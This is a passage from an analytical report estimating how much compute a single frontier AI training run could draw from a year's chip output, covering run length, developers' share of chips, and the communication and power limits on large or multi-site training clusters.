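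Reusing a base model also makes it unclear when a run ends. A developer might train one base model and release several versions over the next year, each with more reinforcement learning. Treating that whole year as one run would give a large T, but no single release would have used all of the compute.

### One fleet at four run lengths

The table shows how much T matters, using the 2.67 million H100s and H200s that Nvidia sold in 2024 as an example. It uses the middle FP8 utilization of 20%, or about 400 teraFLOP/s per chip, and assumes that every chip works on the run from its first day. The last column gives the number of H100s needed for a run of 1e27 FLOP, about twice the estimate for Grok 4.

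| Run length | Compute from the whole fleet | H100s needed for 1e27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 5.5e27 FLOP | 487,000 |
| 100 days | 9.1e27 FLOP | 292,000 |
| 180 days | 1.6e28 FLOP | 162,000 |
| 270 days | 2.5e28 FLOP | 108,000 |

The longest run has 4.5 times the compute of the shortest, whereas the highest estimate of the number of chips sold in 2025 is about one and a half times the lowest. Published claims about how many chips a run needs are therefore hard to interpret without the run's length. For example, Transformer quotes an Epoch AI researcher's estimate that 1e27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs. At 400 teraFLOP/s per chip, 200,000 H100s would need 146 days to supply that much compute.

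### Chips that arrive during the year

Multiplying N by T assumes that all the chips are working when the run begins. A year's chips don't exist on January 1, however. For a run that starts before all of them are in service, the correct quantity is the total chip-time:

C = P × U × S × ∫ n(t) dt

where n(t) is the number of the year's chips in service at time t and the integral covers the run. If n(t) equals N throughout, the integral is N × T and the formula returns to its usual form.

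The calculation below uses quarterly sales estimates for 2024 to show how large the correction can be. It assumes that all chips sold in a quarter enter service on the last day of that quarter.

| Quarter of 2024 | Epoch AI's estimate of H100s and H200s sold | Time in service by December 31 | Chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 551,000 | 9 months | 413,000 |
| Second | 649,000 | 6 months | 324,000 |
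| Third | 791,000 | 3 months | 198,000 |
| Fourth | 681,000 | none | 0 |
| Total | 2,672,000 | | 935,000 |

If all 2.67 million chips had worked for the whole year, they would have supplied 2.67 million chip-years. The actual total by December 31 is 35% of that, so multiplying the year's output by 365 days would overstate the compute available within the year almost threefold. If the chips had arrived evenly through each quarter and started work at once, they would have supplied 47%.

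Faster growth lowers the proportion because more of the year's chips arrive late. At the 2.5-fold yearly growth given in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, chips that start work at the end of their quarter would supply only 30% of N × one year by December 31.

A run that started on January 1, 2025, with all of 2024's chips would take 128 days, until early May, to match all the computation those chips could have done during 2024. It could also use algorithms that were a year newer.

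A developer could start between those dates and add chips as they arrive. The next table compares three plans for using 2024's chips, assuming that the run must finish by June 30, 2025 and that chips can be used as soon as they arrive. The last column also includes the benefit of starting three months later with better algorithms, using Epoch AI's estimate that algorithms improve threefold per year.

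| Plan | Chip-days by June 30 | Compared with the January start | After adjusting for algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start January 1 with all the chips | 484 million | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Start October 1 and add the last quarter's chips on December 31 | 667 million | 1.38 | 1.05 |
| Start October 1 and add none | 543 million | 1.12 | 0.85 |

Starting in October is better than starting in January only if the developer can add chips to the run, and even then by just 5%. The developer could also have used those chips for other work in the autumn. If algorithms improved twofold per year instead, the October start with added chips would be 16% better than the January start.

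### The delay before chips start work

Chips also take time to get from a sale to a working data center. Epoch AI notes that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and a matter of weeks by late 2025. The delay can be longer when measured from the sales estimates, because Nvidia may record revenue when it sells chips to a server manufacturer, before they reach a data center.

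A one-quarter delay changes the 2024 calculation considerably. Only the chips from the first half of the year would have entered service before December 31, supplying 16% of N × one year. The last chips would have entered service at the end of March 2025.

The delay shortens a run only if its end date is fixed; otherwise the developer can start later. With no delay, a run using all of 2024's chips and ending on June 30, 2025, could last 181 days. A delay of one quarter would leave 91 days and halve the compute. With a delay of two quarters, the last chips would become available just as the run had to end.

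### A range for T and a start date

A reasonable range for T is 60 to 270 days, with a middle value of 120. Epoch AI assumed the same range, two to nine months, in its projections for 2030. The low end is a little below the 72 days of Meta's largest run, and the high end is close to the economic limit of 8.6 months. The middle value is above the documented lengths because runs were getting longer. It is well below the seven months that the trend implies for late 2026 because nobody has confirmed that the trend continued. At 120 days, the 2024 fleet would supply about 1.1e28 FLOP in FP8.

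The simplest start date is the day the last of the year's chips enters service, because N × T then needs no correction. With a one-quarter delay, that is April 1 of the following year. If the run starts earlier, the integral should replace N × T. If it starts later, the developer will also have newer chips, and N can instead be the number of chips that entered service in the twelve months before the run began.

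The start date also determines which year's chips matter for a model released at a given time. If all of 2025's output was in service by April 1, 2026, a 120-day run starting that day would end on July 30. Developers usually release a model some months after doing most of the computing. When Epoch AI compared two Chinese developers' spending with the models they released, it assumed a delay of one quarter. With the same delay, a model trained on 2025's chips would come out around the end of October 2026, or in March 2027 if the run lasted 270 days.

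## What share of the year's chips one run can get

Several AI developers divide each year's chips with cloud customers and other businesses. A developer also uses some of its chips to serve customers and others for experiments, so S is the product of three fractions:

S = (developer's chips ÷ year's output) × (research chips ÷ developer's chips) × (run's chips ÷ research chips)

### How many chips one developer controls

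About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if chips take one quarter to install. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) were together using fewer than 4 million of them. The estimate counts the chips each developer uses, whoever owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs.

| Developer | H100e in December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of the 16 million running | Relative to chips that started work in 2025 |
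|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74M | 1.25–2.19M | 11% | 16% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58M | 1.01–2.55M | 10% | 15% |
| Anthropic | 1.19M | 0.84–1.72M | 7% | 11% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00M | 0.61–1.64M | 6% | 9% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62M | 0.55–0.70M | 4% | 6% |
| All five | 6.13M | | 38% | 57% |

The last column is higher because developers keep their older chips. If the number of running chips tripled in 2025, as cumulative sales did, about 10.7 million H100e came online that year. OpenAI added about 1.36 million, or 13% of them, but a training run could also use the chips OpenAI already had. OpenAI's whole fleet equals 16% of the year's new chips.

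The estimate for OpenAI is one of the firmer ones because the company disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. Epoch AI converts power to chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A megawatt supports about 690 H100s, or enough of the newer GB200s to equal 1,210 H100s. This method gives OpenAI the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, and a separate calculation from its reported spending on cloud computing gives a similar figure of 1.64 million. For Anthropic, the main source is a memo to investors in which OpenAI, a competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts.

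Google's figure requires more guesswork. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, and perhaps 3.4 million were running. It says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, accounts for 35% of the cloud half (mostly through businesses using its Gemini models) and 57% of the other half. That gives DeepMind 46% of Google's machine-learning compute, with a range of 32 to 67%. Meta also splits its chips, using roughly half for the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

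### Research or serving users

Most figures for the research fraction come from company spending. Spending is a fair stand-in for chips if a company pays about the same per chip for research as for other uses. Epoch AI's 2024 figures for OpenAI include projections for the last quarter because they are based on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors that September. Epoch AI took Anthropic's 2025 figures from press reports and those for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai from their stock-market filings. The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's filing, as analyzed in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

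| Developer and period | Research and training | Serving users | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0B | $1.8B | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8B | about $8B | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1B | $2.7B | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9B | at most $3.0B | at least 66% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142M | $38M | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183M | $9M | 95% |

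Anthropic counts its employees' own use of its AI model, Claude, as research, so the share available for training is somewhat lower than 66%. Of the two largest companies, OpenAI saw its research share fall as its products grew, while Anthropic's rose even though its revenue was 14 times as high as a year earlier.

A company can change this split. Anthropic says it runs its compute as a single shared resource and that customers want more than it can supply. It could therefore move chips from customers to a training run for a few months, though it would lose revenue. OpenAI probably couldn't reassign to training the chips that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to Microsoft's own customers, so the table of developers leaves them out. Those chips may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet.

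### How much of the research goes into one run

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three developers' spending on research computing with the cost of training their released models. The final training runs took 9.6% of the research computing spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, producing synthetic training data, and models that the companies never released.

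The research totals for the two Chinese companies come from the documents they published before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. For most models, Denain and Wu estimated the cost from the training compute:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × MFU × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The cost estimates use an MFU of 15 to 35% for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At 25% MFU and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 1e24 FLOP in BF16 on H800s would take 1.1 million chip-hours and cost about $2.2 million. MiniMax's result depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%, but this is too low because MiniMax's research total still includes work on Hailuo.

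Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger fraction on final runs, since they can copy what has worked elsewhere and skip some experiments. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds. Denain and Wu also warn that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs would account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. The spending share is the better guide to S, because S counts chips and U accounts for how efficiently they work.

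A more serious problem is that these percentages compare runs lasting a few months with a whole year of spending. T already accounts for the length of the run, so setting S to 10% would count the short duration twice. S should be the fraction of the research chips that the run uses while it is in progress.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days in 2024. A run at the geometric means of those ranges, 63,000 chips and 122 days, would cost about $390 million at $2.12 per chip-hour, or 8% of OpenAI's $5 billion in research spending. At that price, $5 billion would rent about 270,000 H100s for the full year, so the run occupied 23% of the research chips while it lasted, about three times its share of the year's spending.

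An estimate based on OpenAI's power capacity suggests a higher percentage. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later. Growth at a constant percentage rate would put it at around 210,000 in mid-July, the middle of the run. If 74% of those chips were used for research, GPT-4.5 used 41% of the research chips. Given the uncertainty in the number of chips, the two methods give a range of 15% to 65%, and 30% is a reasonable middle value.

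Runs at other companies took very different shares of their fleets. If the 32,000 GPUs Meta used for Llama 4 Behemoth were H100s, they were about 13% of its AI laboratory's fleet at the end of 2024. Grok 3's estimated 100,000 H100s were about half of xAI's fleet at that time. Both fleets include chips that served users, so these percentages correspond to the research fraction multiplied by the run fraction.

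### The product for OpenAI

The middle values below describe OpenAI at the end of 2025. The range for its chips comes from the 90% interval, and the other two ranges are judgments based on the evidence above.

| Fraction | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chips ÷ chips that started work in 2025 | 12% | 16% | 20% |
| Research chips ÷ OpenAI's chips | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Run's chips ÷ research chips | 15% | 30% | 60% |
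| S | 0.7% | 2.4% | 8.6% |

The three fractions are unlikely to all be at their low ends or all at their high ends. If their errors are independent, S is probably between 1% and 5%. The middle value of S is equivalent to about 260,000 H100e, which could supply roughly 1e27 FLOP in 120 days at the middle FP8 utilization. As a rough check, Grok 3's chips were about 2% of the 5 million H100e that the main chipmakers sold in 2024.

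The same S applies to a run that starts in April 2026 with all of 2025's output in service. If OpenAI still had 11% of all running chips by then, its fleet would be about 2.2 million H100e, equal to 17% of the 13 million sold in 2025.

S will rise if the leading developers keep growing faster than the chip supply. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's fleet roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. Another year like that would raise its share of the stock from 11% to about 15%. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% and kept up that pace, they would have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. Developers can't keep outgrowing the supply once a few of them have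 most of the chips.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers regularly disclose how they allocate compute, which may lead to better data on the research and run fractions.

### Mergers, requisition and national programs

A single run could get far more than 5% if developers combined their chips or a government took control of them. The cases below are hypothetical, except for the transactions described in the first one.

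If the five developers in the first table merged, their combined fleet would equal 57% of the chips that started work in 2025. If the merged company allocated its chips as OpenAI does in the middle case, S would be 8.6%. With the high values for research and for the single run, S would be 24%. Competition regulators would have to approve the merger, and the company would own or rent several incompatible kinds of chip. Anthropic alone uses Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD chips.

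Developers can also pool chips without merging. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. Google has a deal to rent another 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX. But long contracts can make it hard for an owner to reclaim its chips. Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $114.5 billion between 2026 and 2033, and neither side can easily leave the deal, so Google couldn't simply take that capacity back for its own training run.

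A government could get a larger share by requisitioning chips. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. The same share of the chips running at the end of 2025 would be 11.5 million H100e, or 108% of the chips that started work during the year, so S can exceed 1 when a run also uses older chips. Renting that many for 120 days at $2 per H100e-hour would cost about $66 billion. The government would need the legal power to take the chips, and it would interrupt the services that run on them, including OpenAI's products, which have around a billion users. It would also be taking over a larger effort, relative to GDP, than the Manhattan or Apollo projects. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts the capital spending of five technology companies at 2.3% of US GDP in the first nine months of 2026, well above the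 peak of either project.

A national program restricted to domestic chips would get a large share of a small output. Huawei and Cambricon sold about 560,000 H100e in 2025, around 4% of the world total. If China put all of them into a single run, it would have about twice as many H100e as OpenAI's run in the middle case, even though OpenAI's whole fleet is three times as large. The program would have to take the chips from the companies that bought them, and might have to do without many. If "domestic" meant chips made entirely within China's supply chain, the US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 Ascends might apply, and the total would be only about 130,000 H100e.

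### Does a small share make the total useless?

Calculating a year's total chip output is more useful for a run several years away than for one starting soon, even if the run gets only a few percent of the chips. For a run starting soon, an analyst who knows the developer's fleet can start there and ignore N, since output multiplied by the developer's share equals the size of that fleet. Nobody knows the fleet for a run several years away, but the chip supply limits how large it could be.

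The total can also be used to check whether a forecast run is physically possible. Dividing the run's compute by what the whole year's output could supply gives the share S of the chips that it would need. In a 120-day run at 20% utilization in FP8, the 13 million H100e of 2025 could supply about 5.3e28 FLOP. A run of 1e27 FLOP would need 2% of the chips, an ordinary share. A run of 1e28 would need 19%, more than OpenAI's entire fleet, so anyone forecasting it should explain where the chips would come from. A run of 1e29 would need 24 million H100e, more than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Even at 35% utilization, the top of the FP8 range, it would need about 14 million, more than the whole year's output.

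## Joining the chips into one training cluster

Multiplying N by P assumes that a million chips can do a million times the work of one. That is nearly true when chips answer users' questions, because each question can go to a different group of chips. But training proceeds in steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text together, combine their gradients, and update the parameters. The next step starts from the new parameters, so no chip can begin it until all of them have finished the current one.

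*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives figures for Falcon-180B, a language model with 180 billion parameters, trained on 4,096 A100s in batches of about 4 million tokens. Each step took about 4.5e18 FLOP, which the chips could do in 8 seconds at 45% of their peak. A cluster 100 times as large could do the same arithmetic in 0.08 seconds. The chips would still have to exchange their results at every step, and as the cluster grew, the exchange would soon take longer than the arithmetic.

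### Four ways to divide the work

Developers of large models usually combine several methods of dividing a training step among chips.

| Method | How it divides the work | What the chips send |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes part of the batch | Gradients for every parameter, once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | Each chip holds a piece of every matrix in a layer | Partial results for every token, several times per layer |
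| Pipeline parallelism | Each group of chips holds some of the layers | Each token's intermediate values, whenever it moves to the next group |
| Expert parallelism | Each group of chips holds some of the experts in an MoE model | Each token's intermediate values, on the way to its expert and back |

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that this list is complete. A developer can split a single matrix multiplication only along the batch or the dimensions of the weight matrix. Any further split must assign different multiplications to different chips, either from different layers or from different experts.

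In data parallelism, the copies of the model add up their gradients at every step and then distribute the totals, so each copy receives about two numbers per parameter. For Falcon-180B, that is 360 billion numbers, or 720 gigabytes at 16 bits each. If the larger cluster just used 100 times as many copies, each would have to receive those 720 gigabytes in less than a tenth of a second.

The other methods send an amount of data that depends on the number of tokens. Pipeline parallelism needs the least communication, but it leaves some groups idle at the start and end of each step. Tensor parallelism needs much more, although on large clusters its traffic grows only with the square root of the number of pieces each matrix is split into. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that a growing cluster should expand all the methods together, because each adds more overhead as a developer relies on it more.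 In their simplest calculation, a cluster 16 times as large would have twice as many copies of the model, twice as many pipeline groups, and four times as many pieces per matrix.

### The critical batch size

The easiest way to use more chips is to enlarge the batch and give each new group of chips its own portion. The gradient from one batch is a noisy estimate of the best direction in which to change the parameters. A larger batch makes the estimate more accurate, which lets the developer take a bigger step. Once the estimate is good, though, more examples barely improve it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula from earlier research:

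progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + b_noise/b)

Here b is the batch size, and b_noise is the batch size at which a step makes half of its maximum possible progress. In this model, b_noise is also the critical batch size. The formula gives the following values:

| Batch ÷ critical size | Progress per step, as a share of the maximum | Tokens needed, compared with a very small batch |
|---|---|---|
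| 0.1 | 9% | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 50% | 2 times |
| 2 | 67% | 3 times |
| 4 | 80% | 5 times |
| 10 | 91% | 11 times |

A developer training at the critical batch size who doubled both the chips and the batch would finish in 75% of the original time, instead of 50%. With ten times the chips and batch, the run would take 55% of the original time. The chips would stay busy, so MFU would remain high even though most of the extra arithmetic did little to train the model.

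Keeping the batch at the critical size limits how many chips data parallelism can use. To stay busy, an H100 must process about 300 tokens with each 8-bit weight it fetches from memory. A batch of 4 million tokens could therefore occupy only about 13,000 H100s through data parallelism alone, even if each had enough memory for the whole model. Larger clusters must also split the model across chips.

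The critical batch size grows as a model improves, because the remaining errors are subtler and take more examples to detect. How fast it grows is uncertain. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's main assumption is that it rises with the one-sixth power of training compute, so 100 times the compute allows a batch 2.2 times as large. Researchers at DeepSeek reported that it rises with roughly the one-third power, which would allow a batch 4.6 times as large for the same increase in compute.

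At either rate, batch size grows more slowly than the training data. Under the Chinchilla rule, a common guideline of about 20 training tokens per parameter, 100 times the compute means ten times the tokens. The run would then need 4.6 times as many steps at the slower rate, or 2.2 times as many at the faster one. For the run to take the same amount of time, each step would have to be shorter by the same factor.

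### The latency wall

A training step has a minimum duration. Each token has to pass through every layer in order, and the gradients then have to pass back in reverse. Even the smallest matrix multiplication takes time, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured at about 4.5 microseconds on an A100. They allow another 4.5 microseconds for communication between chips, for a total of 9 microseconds per multiplication.

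Their model has 100 blocks of layers, with two multiplications in each block on the way forward and two on the way back. The minimum time per step is therefore

100 × 4 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, which allows at most 2.2 billion steps. With 4 million tokens per step, the run could process about 8.8e15 tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough data for a model with 4.4e14 parameters. The compute for the run is then

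6 × 4.4e14 × 8.8e15 ≈ 2.3e31 FLOP

There is a limit to how large a training run can be completed in three months, however many chips are added. Researchers call this limit the latency wall, and it is about 46,000 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

The limit depends strongly on the assumptions. Doubling the batch size or the run length doubles both the number of tokens and the size of the model, which quadruples the limit. Halving the minimum time per multiplication has the same effect. Using more tokens per parameter lowers the limit. DeepSeek-V3 used 400 tokens per active parameter, and at that ratio the same number of tokens would allow only about 1e30 FLOP. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI put the limit between 3e30 and 1e32 FLOP.

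### When communication lowers utilization

Well before the latency wall, chips begin to spend a noticeable part of each step waiting for data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month runs and searched for the best way to divide each one. They defined the threshold as the point where utilization falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. The results for H100s were:

| Hardware | Ordinary model | MoE model |
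|---|---|---|
| H100s in servers of eight | 2e28 FLOP | 7e28 FLOP |
| The same, with a tenth of the latency | 1e29 FLOP | 7e28 FLOP |
| The same, with the server's fast links extended to every chip | 4e29 FLOP | 7e29 FLOP |
| Both improvements | 5e31 FLOP | 1e32 FLOP |

Past the threshold, the work a cluster does grows less than in proportion to its number of chips. When bandwidth is the limit, utilization typically falls in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so ten times the chips would do 4.6 to 5.6 times as much work. When latency is the limit, adding chips does not increase the work done.

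The growth of the critical batch size matters more than any hardware improvement in the table. If that size grows at DeepSeek's faster rate, the threshold for ordinary models rises from 2e28 to 3e33 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that result rather optimistic. Their simulation also ignores hardware failures and assumes that an MoE model's tokens spread evenly over its experts, so real clusters should do worse than it predicts.

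Hardware has also changed since 2024. The simulated H100s had fast links only within groups of eight, while a GB200 rack connects 72 chips. Current clusters are therefore closer to the case where every chip has fast links, although a faster chip also needs more data per second to run at full speed. The 2e28 threshold is probably somewhat low for the newest racks.

None of these limits matters yet for a single developer's run on 2025's chips, because a run of 1e27 FLOP is a twentieth of the lowest H100 threshold. They do matter when estimating what the whole year's output could do together. In three months at 20% utilization in FP8, the 13 million H100e sold in 2025 could supply about 4e28 FLOP, which is twice the threshold for an ordinary model but below the threshold for an MoE model.

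### The largest sites

A cluster with fast internal links has to be in one place, so its size depends on how many chips a developer can power and cool there. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Meta's Prometheus site held the record in late May 2026 with 760,000 H100e, and Epoch AI expected SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 to pass it in July with 1.1 million. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, updated in November 2026, describes Colossus 2 as the world's largest.

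The table compares the largest site at the end of each year with that year's chip output. The 2026 row uses the July projection for Colossus 2 and assumes that chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold per year.

| Year | Largest site | H100e at the site | Year's output in H100e | Site ÷ output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 5 million | 2% |
| 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, used by Anthropic) | 470,000 | 13 million | 3.6% |
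| 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 30 million | 3.7% |

Sites already planned would do little to change this. The largest is Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch AI expects to reach 3.7 million H100e in January 2028. That would be about 5% of 2027's output if sales kept growing at the same rate. A training run may also get only part of a site. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the software company Cursor all use Colossus 2, for example.

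Power is the main obstacle to a larger site. Epoch AI's conversion for GB200s is 1,210 H100e per megawatt. At that rate, Colossus 2 would need about 0.9 gigawatts, and a single site with all 13 million H100e of 2025's output would need almost 11 gigawatts. The nearly 300 data centers in Northern Virginia, the largest data center hub in the United States, had connections for about 5 gigawatts when Epoch AI studied the power supply in 2024.

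The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months. The record for computing capacity has grown faster, which implies that the largest sites get about 40% more computing capacity from each watt every year.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* extrapolated the growth of the largest systems from 2019 to early 2025. Each year, the number of chips in them grew 1.6-fold and their power needs doubled. If both trends continued, the largest system in June 2030 would have 2 million chips and need 9 gigawatts. Those chips would be between 1% and 27% of the year's output.

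That range is so wide because both the starting output and its growth rate are uncertain. At the low end, the world starts by making 2 million AI chips a year, and output grows 1.3-fold annually for five years, to 7.4 million. At the high end, it starts at 4.5 million and output doubles every year, to 144 million. Both starting points look too low now. Epoch AI's sales estimates imply about 9.6 million chips in 2025, although many were slower than the chips in the largest clusters. Starting from that figure, with the same growth rates, 2 million chips would be about 0.7 to 6% of output in 2030.

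The largest sites have also grown faster than extrapolated. The extrapolated size for June 2026 was 500,000 H100e, but Prometheus had already passed 750,000. Colossus 2 was due to reach 1 million a year before the extrapolated date of June 2027.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* predicts that power will become the main constraint by 2030, ahead of chips and money. A 9-gigawatt site would need as much electricity as nine nuclear reactors generate. Epoch AI thought 1 to 5 gigawatts more likely for one campus in 2030, enough for a training run of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP. A developer using many sites could draw on 2 to 45 gigawatts. The central estimate of 8 gigawatts assumes that US data centers have 30 gigawatts for AI, one company controls a third of that, and 80% of its share goes to a single run.

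### Training across several sites

Developers have already trained models at more than one site. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Google's Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 both reportedly used several clusters. The open questions are how far apart the sites can be and how much data they have to exchange.

Distance alone causes little trouble, even if the sites synchronize at every step. Epoch AI considered an 11,000-kilometer fiber-optic loop connecting data centers across the United States. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to go around the loop, and each synchronization takes two trips, so a 300-day run would have time for about 240 million updates. With batches of 60 million tokens, the size GPT-4 is rumored to have reached, the run could use about 6e31 FLOP.

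Bandwidth is a tighter limit. A model with 16 trillion parameters has 16 terabytes of gradients at 8 bits each, and the sites have to send them around the loop twice. Each update would take about 5 seconds through a single high-end network switch, which handles 51.2 terabits per second. At that speed, a 300-day run could reach only about 3e28 FLOP. But developers can install more switches and fibers, and Epoch AI expected links of 4,000 to 20,000 terabits per second to be feasible by 2030. Those links would support runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP, at a modest cost compared with the chips.

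Another approach is to synchronize less often. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed a method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which works as follows:

1. Each site starts with a copy of the model and trains it on its own data for a set number of steps, without contacting the others.
2. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved since the last synchronization.
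3. The sites average these movements and use the result to update a shared model. The update includes momentum, which carries over part of the previous updates and works much better than simply averaging the copies.
4. Each site replaces its copy with the shared model and starts again.

If the sites synchronize every 24 steps, they send a twenty-fourth as much data in total, but they still send it all at once. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends them one at a time while training continues, but every site still has to wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Sites send fragments to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived and gives more weight to sites that have processed more tokens. A site that breaks down misses some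 updates and catches up later.

Google DeepMind (2026) used this method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, with links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. At 16 bits per parameter, one copy of that model is 192 gigabits, so sending it once at 5 gigabits per second takes 38 seconds. Ordinary data parallelism would send about twice that much at every step. If the model were divided into 24 fragments and one were sent per step, each fragment would take less than 2 seconds to send.

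Training across separate groups of chips with Decoupled DiLoCo causes very little measured loss of quality. Douillard and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, both conventionally and with Decoupled DiLoCo on eight groups of chips. The average score on text tests was 70.1 with conventional training and 69.8 with Decoupled DiLoCo. On image tests, the scores were 58.7 and 58.8, respectively. The method also matched conventional training for models of 2 and 9 billion parameters and for small MoE models.

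Training in separate groups also loses less time to chip failures. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, conventional training completed 58% of the cluster's potential work, even when it could continue on the healthy chips. Training in eight groups completed 88%.

The method could also make it easier to add chips during a run. Douillard and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with four groups and raised the number to 16 for half of the computation. Training took 62% of the original time, almost exactly as expected if half of the work ran four times as fast. With the same additions, conventional training took 80%, because it had to move the model to the new chips and synchronize over slower links.

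A run that uses a large part of a year's chips would be far bigger than anything in these tests. Training the 5-billion-parameter model took about 3e22 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. The experiments used at most thousands of real chips, and the million-chip results are simulations of failures, not of a million chips training a model. Each group must still work as a conventional cluster, so a developer with a few very large sites would face the usual limits within each site.

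Other researchers have pointed out weaknesses in the earlier versions. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) notes that most comparisons measured prediction error and rarely tested the models after fine-tuning. Douillard and colleagues report that their method does not harm later training stages. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* says the original method's synchronization needs a lot of bandwidth and is easily disrupted by slow machines. Its alternative lets the copies agree only approximately, but it was tested only up to about a billion parameters. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) claims to reduce communication to as little as a sixteenth of DiLoCo's.

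The best reason to expect DiLoCo to scale is that its results improve relative to conventional training as models get larger, though the evidence covers only a narrow range of sizes. For a run on a few sites, synchronizing at every step over very fast links is expensive but better understood. Developers would need DiLoCo mainly if they had to combine many sites with weak connections.

### Mixing different chips

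A year's output includes H100s, Blackwells, TPUs, Trainiums and Ascends, and a cluster that mixes them can deliver less compute than the sum of their H100e ratings. Suppose a developer combined 1 million H100s with 1 million B200s, for a total rating of 3.3 million H100e. If every chip got the same amount of work, the B200s would finish early and wait for the H100s, so the cluster would perform like 2 million H100s, or 61% of its rating.

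Giving the B200s 2.3 times as much work would recover most of the loss, but it is hard to do exactly. Faster chips do not always have proportionally more memory, and a chip can only work on the part of the model it can hold. Chips also support different number formats, so an A100 is worth only about half its H100e rating in an FP8 run.

Chips from different makers are even harder to combine. Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascends each have their own programming tools, so engineers would have to write and tune a version of the training program for each and make sure that all versions train the same model. The fastest links generally connect only one maker's chips, so traffic between different makers' chips would use the slower data center network. Utilization would probably start low on any chip type new to the team.

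DiLoCo makes it easier to mix chip types because each group can use a single type and work at its own speed. Douillard and colleagues tested this with eight groups of TPUs, four of one generation and four of another. They adjusted the number of chips in each group to allow for different amounts of memory, but the slowest group was still 18% behind the fastest. They also added another 10% of random variation.

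| When the central program combines updates | Useful time | Average text score | Average image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After all eight groups have reported | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| As soon as one group has reported | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| After one group has reported and a short wait for others | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

The short wait kept all the chips busy with almost no loss of quality, which shows that DiLoCo can tolerate modest differences in speed. But the model had only 2 billion parameters, and all the chips came from Google and ran the same software, so the test does not show that a developer could combine H100s, TPUs and Ascends in one run.

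### How the limits enter the formula

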